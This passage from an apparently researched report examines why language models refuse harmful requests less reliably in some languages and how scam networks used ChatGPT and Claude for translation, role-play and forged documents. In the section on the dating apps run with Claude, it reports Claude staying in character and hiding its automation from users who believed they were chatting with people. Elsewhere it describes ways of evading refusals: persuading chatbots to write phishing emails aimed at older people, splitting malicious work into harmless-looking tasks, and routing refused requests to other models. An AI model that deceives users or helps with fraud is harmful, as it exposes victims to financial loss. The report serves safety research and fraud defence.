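A check on general ability raises the same doubt. Aziz and colleagues gave the models a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the six languages to show that the repair did no damage. Before the repair, the models scored between 23% and 35%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. Either the models understood little in these languages or the test understated their ability.

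### Harmless requests that look harmful

The harmless requests in the June study were ordinary instructions that differed from the harmful ones in topic and wording. A model could separate the two groups by these surface features without recognising harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this in September using XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer program, along with harmful counterparts. They trained a classifier on the activations for English requests and applied it to nine other languages. These are some of the AUC scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

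| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Separation was nearly perfect in every language tested with ordinary harmless requests. With requests that sounded dangerous, it stayed high in Vietnamese and Hindi, fell sharply in Telugu and Swahili, and was little better than guessing in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results.

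Translation quality does not seem to explain the drop. When Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English, the Telugu and Vietnamese versions matched the originals about equally well, yet Telugu lost about ten times as much separation as Vietnamese. Another possible cause is the way models split words into pieces. Qwen used about eight pieces of Telugu for each English word, but it used about five in both Hindi and Amharic, and only Amharic lost much separation. Nine languages are too few to settle the cause.

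The study did not measure refusals, and its methods section mistakenly describes both halves of the XSTest comparison as safe. An average translation-quality score can also stay high when a translation loses a single word, which may be all that makes a request harmless. Even so, the study's harder comparison is closer to fraud than the June study's, because a signal that separates weapons from recipes may not separate a fake parcel notice from a real one.

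*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes weaker refusals outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. Across 14 languages, the directions associated with refusal were roughly parallel, but the two kinds of request formed less distinct groups outside English. However, the paper's measure of separation does not track refusals well. In Llama 3.1 8B, separation was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

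Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, applied the same method to Qwen2.5 14B and found a closer match between weak separation and compliance. Adding the English refusal direction to the model's activations had very different effects in three languages:

| Language | Separation score | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24% | 1% |
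| Tajik | 0.065 | 92% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 88% | 41% |

English had a separation score of 0.356 and a compliance rate of 4.9%. The added signal prevented about half of the compliance in Tajik and Bashkir, so the model could still refuse in those languages, but a large gap remained. The harm signal in Bashkir was most similar to the English signal at layers after the one Ivanova used for the main comparison, so looking at a single layer can make a signal seem weaker than it is.

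The choice of layer may also have affected Oppong and colleagues' finding that most combinations of model and African language kept less than 10% of the English signal. They did not add or remove the signal, so their evidence is only correlational. Their results also conflict with the June study's in one case, Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili. Oppong and colleagues found a slightly negative signal, while Aziz and colleagues found that the model separated harmful from harmless requests well above chance. The two teams used different requests, and one took its direction from English alone while the other combined ten languages.

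### Separating the language from the request

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the causes using only the models' answers. They tested 16 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, most of them at four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 300.

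Their formula, described earlier, has separate terms for the difficulty of a language ($\gamma$), one model's weakness in it ($\delta$), and problems with a single request in it ($\tau$). Different combinations of values can give the same predictions. For example, raising $\gamma$ for Swahili by 1 and lowering every Swahili $\tau$ by 1 would leave every prediction unchanged. To prevent this, the researchers chose 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages and kept their $\tau$ values close to zero. They also assumed that most other $\tau$ values were near zero unless there was clear evidence otherwise.

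Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated requests from 1 to 5 to check how much of $\tau$ translation errors explained. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, even though the test set was supposed to contain native translations. One Bengali translation turned a question about selling drugs into one about selling medicine.

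The ratings had almost no correlation with $\tau$ (−0.01), but the worst translations still mattered. Requests with ratings of 1 or 2 had an average $\tau$ of 0.58, compared with 0.125 for those rated 4 or 5. The formula shows what this difference means in practice. Take a request with the average value of $\alpha$, 2.72, and a model for which $A - D = 1$ before $\tau$ is subtracted:

$$\sigma(2.72\times 1)\approx 94\%, \qquad \sigma\big(2.72\times(1-0.125)\big)\approx 92\%, \qquad \sigma\big(2.72\times(1-0.58)\big)\approx 76\%$$

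The chance of a safe answer falls from 94% to 92% at the $\tau$ typical of a good translation, and to 76% at the $\tau$ typical of a bad one. However, there were too few bad translations to explain the overall pattern.

The native speakers also looked at 30 perfectly translated requests with some of the highest values of $\tau$ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. For instance, a request that mentions the FBI or a US social security number may not suggest danger as clearly in Bengali. This fits the idea that models fail to detect the harm, but the sample was small and each language had only one annotator.

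Fraud was among the subjects most affected. Requests labelled as fraud accounted for ten of the 100 highest values of $\tau$, with an average of 2.78. But such rankings can depend on very few requests. The question about hot-wiring a car alone accounted for seven of the 15 highest.

The study's clearest evidence against failure to understand as a general explanation comes from its check on Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only 2.2% of the answers checked, and about 4% of those in Javanese, showed a failure to understand, and excluding them changed the unsafe rate in each language by less than one percentage point.

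### Which explanation the evidence favours

The reason depends on the model and the language. For small open models in languages with very little training text, the best-supported explanation is that the model has only a weak signal that a request is harmful, and this signal often fails to trigger a refusal. The June study's title overstates the evidence that models recognize harm but fail to act on it. Its text claims only that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures, and its results support that claim. Missing the harm and failing to act on it may also both result from the same weak signal, which can be too weak to distinguish similar requests or to trigger a refusal.

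For fraud, a larger share of the failures may come from the model not recognizing the harm, because fraudulent requests closely resemble legitimate ones. This is an inference from Balani and Panda's results, since none of these studies of activations reports results for fraud separately.

Researchers outside the companies cannot inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT and Claude. In the May study, different model families showed opposite patterns when given the same translated requests. Bad translation or the difficulty of a language cannot easily explain this. Differences in how developers train their models to refuse are a more likely cause, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

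Better language ability alone would probably not close the gap. English is usually the language that models know best, yet more than a third of the configurations in the May study were least safe in English. *GuardPhish* found that models good at detecting phishing could still write it, and Islam and colleagues found large differences between registers of Bengali. The June study also raised refusals substantially without teaching the models to know the languages better.

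A model's ability in a language still affects whether it refuses. The harm signal held up best in languages with plenty of training text, even for requests that were hard to tell apart, so more text may strengthen it. But more text does not guarantee refusal, and *How I Aligned Your Model* notes that refusal training done only in English carries over unevenly to other languages. As a model's Khmer improves, some of its garbled answers to fraud requests will become refusals and others usable scam messages. Safety training that works in Khmer would increase the share that become refusals.

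## What scam operations ask language models to do

Refusals can prevent fraud only if scammers ask for things that a model might refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how scammers used ChatGPT and Claude before being banned. The scammers mostly used the models to translate, chat in character and do office work. Some requests were as openly criminal as those in refusal tests, but the companies describe fewer of them.

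The table lists the main fraud cases in order of publication. The companies reported the figures for scale, and OpenAI based its figures largely on what the scammers wrote.

| Published | Operation | Languages or targets | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Romance baiting, Cambodia | Chinese to and from Japanese and English | Single transfers of thousands of dollars |
| February 2025 | Task scam, Cambodia | Urdu and English | None given |
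| June 2025 | "Wrong Number" task scam, Cambodia | Chinese to and from English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole | None given |
| August 2025 | Telegram bot for romance scammers | Service in Chinese; targets in the US, Japan and Korea | Over 10,000 monthly users of the bot |
| October 2025 | Investment fraud, Cambodia and Nigeria; scam centre, Myanmar | Targets in several countries, including the US | None given |
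| February 2026 | "Date Bait" fake dating agency, Cambodia | Indonesian, with Chinese among the staff | Hundreds of targets at a time |
| February 2026 | "False Witness" fake law firms, Cambodia | American English | Thousands of dollars from individual victims |
| July 2026 | Poipet network, Cambodia | Not named | Hundreds of targets |
| September 2026 | Dating-app network, China | Targets in the US | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |

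### Both sides of the conversation

OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a task scam whose Chinese-speaking staff used ChatGPT mainly as an interpreter. When a target wrote in Swahili, the scammer had ChatGPT translate the message into Chinese and then translate a Chinese reply into Swahili. The network did the same in five other languages.

About half of this work was therefore translating the targets' own words. A model has no reason to refuse to translate a question about when wages will arrive. The scammers' replies were often just as ordinary, such as instructions for the next task or encouragement about bonuses. Later messages contained more signs of a scam, including one that told a target to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and transfer it to an unnamed merchant.

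Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole seem to be the kind of languages that worry holders of the safety-gap view, because they have far less training text than English. Most refusal tests put a harmful request in the target's language, but these scammers spoke Chinese and needed the other language only as input or output. A low refusal rate for requests written in Swahili is therefore a poor guide to how ChatGPT treats a Chinese speaker who wants a Swahili translation. In the closest test, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, changing which part of a request was in another language changed Gemini's refusals only slightly.

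ChatGPT's skill in Kinyarwanda probably mattered more to this network than its refusals in that language. Few people in Cambodia can interpret between Chinese and Kinyarwanda, so the operation needed software to hold the conversation at all. But it did not need ChatGPT in particular, since ordinary translation services also cover these languages.

The network used ChatGPT for only some of its work. It used ChatGPT to generate the first text message, which it sent to apparently random British mobile numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The introductions that followed on WhatsApp and Telegram do not seem to have come from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI describes them as routine messages that would suit almost any conversation. A refusal to write such an introduction would cause little delay, because a scammer needs only one in each language, whereas a live chat needs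 new text every few minutes.

The two cases from February 2025 follow the same pattern. In the romance-baiting case, OpenAI found that the scammers used ChatGPT to write public comments, often under posts about golf by men over 40, many of them in medical professions. They more often used it to translate private chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes an operation in Urdu and English in which "recruiter" personas advertised the job, and "mentor" personas taught targets how to do it and later explained why the targets had to pay. The mentors accounted for more of the ChatGPT activity. This fits what compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues, that most of the labour goes into the stages before payment.

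### Writing in character

Some scammers asked ChatGPT to invent people as well as translate. OpenAI reports that a network that probably operated from Cambodia had it write detailed biographies of fake investment experts and employees at fake trading firms, then social media messages in their voices. The scammers then pasted in what appeared to be replies from targets and asked ChatGPT to respond in character.

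A novelist or game designer might ask for much the same thing. The combination is more suspicious than any one part, especially if the character is an investment expert and the replies seem to come from a real person. In the earlier romance-baiting case, the biographies usually described the invented woman as dabbling in online investment. A model given both the biography and the chat would have had some sign of a scam, but a model that only translated the next message would not.

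Another Cambodian network staged an entire WhatsApp group. One account posed as an investment expert and about five others as investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers wrote the conversation in Chinese and had ChatGPT translate it in a single block. The request therefore contained both the sales pitch and the fake investors' enthusiasm, which is more evidence of a scam than most requests contain. But someone who had been added to a Chinese investment group and wanted to know what its members were saying would paste in the same kind of text.

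The fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men combined people and automation. According to OpenAI, which calls the operation "Date Bait", it worked as follows:

1. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a high-end dating and escort service. The scammers showed them to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.
2. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram.
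3. On Telegram, automated replies and workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation and directed the men to fake dating platforms.
4. A "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed them to complete paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit.
5. The scammers invented further fees to extract one last large payment, then blocked the victim.

The operation's Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with its Indonesian-speaking workers. If ChatGPT had refused to write to targets in Indonesian, those workers could have written the messages, though perhaps more slowly. Such refusals would not have affected the translation between staff, which is hard to distinguish from office communication at any company with a foreign manager.

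Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot marketed to romance scammers that gave them access to several companies' models. Its advertising recommended Claude, the "high EQ model", for emotionally intelligent replies, and other models supplied images. In one example, a user asked for a compliment to send to a potential victim. A compliment is harmless in any language, so the request alone would not show that the bot was meant for scams.

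Anthropic believes the bot helped scammers write persuasive messages without the mistakes that give non-native speakers away, but it did not test this on the people who received them. The figure of over 10,000 monthly users does not count victims, and Anthropic does not report how many users cheated anyone or how many of the messages came from Claude.

### The dating apps run with Claude

In the largest published case by number of people reached, a Chinese studio used Claude to build and operate more than 20 dating apps, which advertised their users as human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person, or nearly seven a day.

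For comparison, someone who sent a message every 30 seconds for a twelve-hour shift would send 1,440 a day, so matching Claude's output would take about 117 people working every day. This is only an illustration, but it indicates how much writing a model can take over when nobody has to approve each message.

About three in four profiles were AI personas, and the rest were real people. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that the studio hired these people mainly for video calls, which made the apps seem authentic. The workers also followed users on social media. When they chatted with users, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and they tapped one. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and bought in-app coins when these ran out.

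The studio instructed Claude never to admit that a persona was automated, to deflect requests for photos and video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visits and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

The instructions resembled ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Claude could see the instruction to hide the automation, but a legitimate companion app might also tell a model to stay in character. The difference is that users of a companion app know they are talking to software, and Claude could not see how the studio advertised its apps. A user sincerely asking whether they were talking to a bot would have been a clue, and the tracking of suspicious users suggests that at least some people had doubts.

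This case is strong evidence for the ordinary-request view. The targets were in the United States, so the conversations were presumably in English, and better refusals in other languages would have made no difference.

This fraud is unusual because the apps charged people to keep chatting instead of leading them to a fake investment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), points out that the findings come from Anthropic alone. Anthropic did not name the studio, say how much money was lost or report whether anyone had gone to the police.

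### Office work and signs of forced labour

Scam centres do much of the same administrative work as other employers. OpenAI reports that one centre, very likely in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft announcements, manage accounts and assign desks and dormitory places. Some of its operators also asked what penalties people face for running online scams, which a journalist or a frightened recruit could also ask.

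OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the Poipet network, named after the Cambodian town where it probably operated. The report describes records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, as well as translated discussions about visas and work permits. The network also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and accommodation. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

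A model could recognise some of these as signs of trafficking even if it never saw a message to a scam victim. But refusing to translate them could hurt the workers. OpenAI could not determine each person's circumstances, and someone trying to understand a debt record or get out of a compound might need the same translation as a manager.

One group of accounts in this network worked on romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Some members used dating personas to introduce fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold. Others promised gambling bonuses that would soon expire, or posed as law enforcement and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. A model that refused to write the police messages would have stopped that part of the business, but the romance chats could have continued.

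### Requests that gave the fraud away

The companies do not sort scammers' requests by how recognisable they were as fraud, but their descriptions make a rough classification possible:

| Task | Sign of fraud in the request itself | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a target's message | None | "Wrong Number", romance baiting, "False Witness" |
| Continue a friendly or romantic chat | Little | Romance baiting, Telegram bot, dating apps |
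| Assign desks and dormitory places | None | Myanmar scam centre |
| Check an advertisement against a platform's rules | Little, unless the user also wants to hide their location | Nigerian investment fraud |
| Write a job offer with very high pay for trivial work | Implausible pay | Task scams |
| Demand a fee before releasing supposed earnings | A common feature of scams | Task scams, "Date Bait" |
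| Pose as police and demand a fine | Impersonation and a demand for money | Poipet |
| Create a passport or a lawyer's membership card | Forgery, unless it is a prop or sample | Poipet, "False Witness" |
| List targets and the amount to take from each | The purpose of the operation | "Date Bait" |

A model could reasonably refuse to forge a passport in any language it understands, but refusing to translate friendly messages would make it useless to many honest people. For requests between these extremes, the wording of the message may be a sign of a scam. For example, the "Wrong Number" network offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, over 500 times the market price, as OpenAI found sellers charging under $10 for a thousand.

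Some of the requests most recognisable as fraud succeeded. The "False Witness" network posed as lawyers who could recover money for earlier fraud victims. It most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from targets, sometimes with instructions to reply in American English or in the style of a lawyer. According to OpenAI, it also obtained fake attorney registration records and a New York State Bar Association membership card from ChatGPT. The Poipet network generated images of forged passports, legal notices and stock-purchase confirmations.

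A New York bar card would normally be in English, so weaker safeguards in other languages probably don't explain why ChatGPT produced it. The failure also counts against part of the ordinary-request view, because it shows that scammers sometimes ask for things a model could recognise and refuse. Better refusals might have kept this network from getting some of its fake documents.

In the "Date Bait" case, scammers used ChatGPT to help produce daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. One person in the same network asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Such remarks would help a company that monitors accounts, even when answering the question does no harm.

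The phishing cases are closer to what refusal tests measure. OpenAI banned accounts used to draft phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency and posing as messages from the government or financial firms. A second group of users, who wrote in Chinese, generated phishing messages in Chinese, English and Japanese. They asked for polite emails from invented academics or conference staff, then adjusted the tone and regional vocabulary. Both groups also worked on malware, and the second appeared to serve Chinese intelligence, so neither is typical of consumer fraud.

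ChatGPT helped the users of the Chinese-language accounts write in several languages, but their emails still contained implausible contact details that could have given the sender away.

### What happened when a model did refuse

OpenAI's accounts of scam networks do not mention any refusals of fraud requests. Some refusals may have gone unreported, because a report on misuse naturally concentrates on what the model did for the scammers. This omission makes it impossible to calculate a refusal rate for real scammers in any language.

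Anthropic reports that an Iranian group used Claude to develop malware and a phishing portal aimed at people in Iran, including a fake login page that collected passwords. It says Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious direct requests but was less consistent when the group split the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless. The group was doing technical work and was probably not after money, so this refusal rate may not apply to someone who wants a fake bank message.

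The same publication describes a Chinese surveillance operation that used Claude to run covert recruitment in Syrian Arabic dialect, although the person behind it did not speak Arabic. Claude translated replies as they arrived, as ChatGPT did for the task scammers, but declined several of the most severe requests, including covert interrogation. Although the operation was not fraud, it shows that a model can refuse the openly harmful parts of a project and still make the rest possible.

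A refusal does not always stop a project. ChatGPT refused to help plan an influence campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later status reports suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without it. In a biology case, a platform's operators set it up to send another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Scammers could do the same, and the Telegram bot already let its users choose between models. Doing so would reduce $s$, the share of texts that scammers could not have obtained elsewhere. However, the effort of building such a workaround suggests that refusals do cause people some trouble.

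None of the published fraud cases describes a scammer changing languages because a model had refused. The nearest example in Anthropic's 2026 report did not involve scams. An AI lab that was trying to copy Claude's abilities asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into various languages, to extract material that Anthropic tries to protect.

### Victims use the same models

People also paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT to ask whether they are scams. OpenAI says this happens millions of times a month, and estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. For every scam operation in its October 2025 report, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT help someone correctly identify the scam.

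ChatGPT could therefore often recognise these frauds from the text a target received. A scammer's request for a translation gave it less reason to suspect fraud. A target can make the same request, since someone who receives a job offer in a foreign language may want to read it before deciding whether to trust it. A model that refused to translate anything resembling a scam would also fail that person. It could instead translate the message and add a warning, which would help a target and do little for a scammer.

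The three-to-one estimate offers limited reassurance because three is a maximum, OpenAI has not published its method, and any undetected scam use would make the true ratio lower. If people check for scams at least two million times a month and the ratio is no higher than three, there would be at least about 670,000 scam uses a month, assuming that OpenAI counted both in the same way.

One check usually protects one person, while a scammer can send a single generated text to thousands. OpenAI does not break the estimate down by language, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT helps people who read Swahili or Indonesian as much as it helps people who read English.

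### What the companies could not see

Both companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical of misuse, so a small operation that only needed help with bank messages in Bengali might never appear. None of the fraud cases in that report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable classes of model, so the cases are weak evidence about how those models would respond.

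The way investigators find scams may favour some languages over others. Meta alerted OpenAI to the Urdu–English task scam, and WhatsApp provided the lead for the Poipet network. Two Cambodian operations sent text messages to OpenAI investigators, one through a British number and the other in a campaign aimed at American numbers. A scam conducted entirely in Kinyarwanda is less likely to reach an investigator's phone, so the small number of published cases in such languages does not show that scams in them are rare.

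Each company also sees only part of an operation. It can read what a scammer typed into its own model, but usually not messages that came from a template, a human writer or another company's model. In the romance-baiting case, OpenAI could see conversations about payments but not whether anyone had sent money. It could also see that some targets called the conversation a scam or told the scammer to leave them alone, and that some of the network's social media posts received no response.

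Loss figures are the least reliable because most come from the scammers, who may exaggerate to impress a supervisor or a target. In the "Date Bait" case, OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' messages suggest income of thousands of dollars a day. Together, these figures would put the average loss per victim between about $70 and $1,350, far below the average of $40,100 in romance scam complaints to the FBI.

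OpenAI shows a letter in which the network demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim. It gives the equivalent as $12,000, but the correct figure at early 2026 exchange rates was about $1,200.

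## Whether AI-written messages deceive more people, and in which language

OpenAI and Anthropic could see what scammers typed, but seldom how their targets reacted. Trials with human participants give better evidence of those reactions, provided they separate the effect of who wrote the message, a person or a model, from the effect of its language. A fake delivery notice in fluent Icelandic may fool more Icelanders than an English one, but it would do so just as well if an Icelander had written it. Nearly every trial so far has varied only the author or only the language.

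### Chatbot-written emails to older Americans

In the best-known test, published by Reuters in September 2025 as *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters had six chatbots write phishing emails in English aimed at older people. Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard University, sent nine of the emails, written by five of the chatbots, to 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to join a behavioural study on emails. About 11% clicked on a link, but the test included no human-written emails for comparison.

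That figure counts people, most of whom received several emails. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of the 268 emails the volunteers received succeeded, or 4.5%. For comparison, Reuters cites the security firm Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their own employees with 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. That is also a rate per email, so the 4.5% is the right figure to compare with it. The chatbots' emails did no better than ordinary test emails, although older volunteers and office workers may behave differently.

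The reporters had picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, which probably raised the click rate. But the volunteers knew they were in a study on emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful. Clicking also doesn't mean that a person would have lost money. One volunteer, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on an offer of discounts he said he didn't need. He had nearly lost $200 in a real delivery-fee scam the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the charge.

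At first, the chatbots mostly refused requests that made the fraud obvious, but they complied after little persuasion. Their refusals were also inconsistent. For example, Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one when given the same request a few minutes later. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters reported that the chatbot had helped with this kind of request.

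Heiding and Lermen also gave six models 40 requests in English, worded in four styles. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least often. The other four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one style. If a model complies with 70% of such requests in English, the gap $g$ for those requests cannot exceed 30 percentage points in any other language.

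Three former forced labourers told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT in scam compounds to translate, role-play and write credible answers to victims' questions. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent about four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border, said it was the AI tool scammers used most. Their accounts match OpenAI's cases, but they don't show whether the workers found more victims with ChatGPT than they would have without it.

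### Emails by people and emails by models

Early models wrote less effective phishing emails than skilled people did. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a trial with 112 participants, up to 44% clicked on emails from GPT-4 and up to 79% on emails people wrote using psychological techniques.

That difference disappeared in a later trial with 101 participants, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient. Human experts and a fully automated system each achieved a click rate of 54%, compared with 56% for the system with human help and 12% for the control group. With about 25 people in each group, one click changes a rate by about four points, so the human experts and the automated system could still differ considerably in effectiveness.

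*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies of model-written phishing, cites an industry report that AI-enabled phishing reached click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. These figures match the trial's and may well come from it. If so, the difference between them does not measure what AI adds, because the trial's human experts also reached 54%.

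Larger trials inside universities produced much lower rates. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), recipients clicked on 12.7% of 684 model-written emails and 10.1% of 702 human-written ones. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The largest trial to compare both generic and personalised emails is by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its regular security training. These are the click rates for delivered emails:

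| Kind of email | Written by | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic | Model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised | Person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised | Model | 3,177 | 10.4% |

The paper gives the last figure as 10.0%, calculated as a share of emails sent rather than delivered. For generic emails, whether a person or a model wrote them made no detectable difference, though the person's email was about a password reset and the model's was about a staff survey. For personalised emails, the person did more than twice as well as the models.

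Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by a model almost tripled the click rate. But only staff with information about themselves online received personalised emails, and those staff were also more likely to click on generic ones. Among such staff who were sent generic emails for comparison, the click rate was 5.9%. Compared with that rate, personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.8.

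The 24.2% comes from a single senior researcher with expertise in phishing, so it is weak evidence about an average scammer. The models were small open ones with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. Even these models were far cheaper than the researcher, who spent seven minutes on each email. The automated system took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents per email, or roughly 30 cents per click.

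*Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) found that click rates vary so much between organisations that a result from one may not hold in another, so rates from different trials can't be compared directly. Within each trial, recent models did about as well as people at writing generic emails, and the results for personalised emails are mixed. For short messages, the clearest advantage of using a model is therefore that a scammer can send many more.

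### A week of chatting with a model

Romance baiting depends on weeks of conversation rather than the single decision that an email tests. Gressel and colleagues studied it through a trial and through interviews they held between 2022 and 2025. Of the 145 insiders they interviewed, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions. They also interviewed five victims found through a Chinese support group. For a long time, one victim refused to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution and apologised, then suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's own account and invest as little as the victim liked.

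From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish drafts, write replies based on the chat history, and translate into languages including Arabic, Cantonese and Portuguese. No insider described a model running the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model.

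The trial tested whether a model could do that work. Thirty-two people enrolled, mostly from one university's community, and the 22 who finished came from 12 countries. For seven days, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting in English on WhatsApp with each of two partners, believing that both were people. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. The other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that imitated human texting habits. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

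On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform. The model persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the model more overall ($p = 0.007$). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while the differences in perceived reliability and online trust could have been chance.

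The paper calls the difference in compliance significant but gives no $p$-value for it. Because every participant had both partners, the result depends on how many people installed only one of the two apps. If everyone who obliged the human also obliged the model, six people installed only the model's app and nobody installed only the human's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided with probability

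$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 3\%$$

If just one person had installed only the human's app, the probability would rise to about 7%. The paper does not report this overlap.

The two requests also differed, as the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app it had mentioned two days earlier. The model may also have benefited from having more time, because the human partners were university employees who chatted during their normal working day. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and one described it as a very good listener. A scam worker managing dozens of chats would also be short of time, but would have months of practice and a strong fear of punishment. The researchers think real scammers would probably do better than the human partners did.

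When Gressel and colleagues told participants that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Guessing would have given about 11 correct answers, so participants had evidently noticed something, though it had not stopped them from trusting the model.

Moderation tools did not catch such chats either. The researchers had GPT-4.1 generate 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues that ended before any request for money, then ran them through three tools. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0%, Google's Perspective 1.6% and OpenAI's Moderation API 18.8%, but every flag was a mistake, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment. Llama Guard caught 97.6% of tax-scam dialogues in the same test, so it can detect some kinds of fraud. The other two tools, which mainly detect toxic language, caught none of the tax scams. This supports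 the ordinary-request view, since friendly messages checked one at a time contain little for a filter to flag.

### The same email in English and the local language

*Language as Lure* (Spero, Seow and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that language matters. The study, run with the government of an unnamed Melanesian country, tested 2,000 government employees, all competent in both English and the local language. Each month for four months, every employee received a simulated phishing email in one of the two languages. The four messages were a delivery notice, an airline offer, a request to check a budget and a request to review a church agenda before Sunday's meeting.

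More than 30% of recipients clicked on the church email in the local language, over twice the rate for the English version, according to the University of Auckland's *How email phishing scams can exploit Pacific culture* (2025). The other high-risk email in the local language was a budget request. Both appeared to come from individuals, and emails that appeared to come from companies drew considerably fewer clicks.

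Spero and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people may reason less emotionally in a second language, Melanesian societies place great value on helping others, and people tend to trust members of their own group. Participants' comments fit the third reason. In the University of Auckland's *Phishers target community-minded Pasifika with AI ‘help scams’* (2025), one participant recalled clicking because the email was written correctly in the local language, so it seemed likely to be from a relative or friend. Others assumed scammers would not use the language.

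If people trust messages in the local language because scammers have rarely used it, the effect should weaken as such scams become common, but it could last if people respond because the language signals an obligation to help. The participant's comment about correct language also suggests that a model would have to write the local language well to get the same response.

The study shows only what a scammer gains from having the local-language text, because it did not compare human-written and AI-written messages. It also doesn't show that a plain translation would be enough, since the most successful email relied on the sender knowing that colleagues might discuss a church agenda. A translated airline offer had no such advantage.

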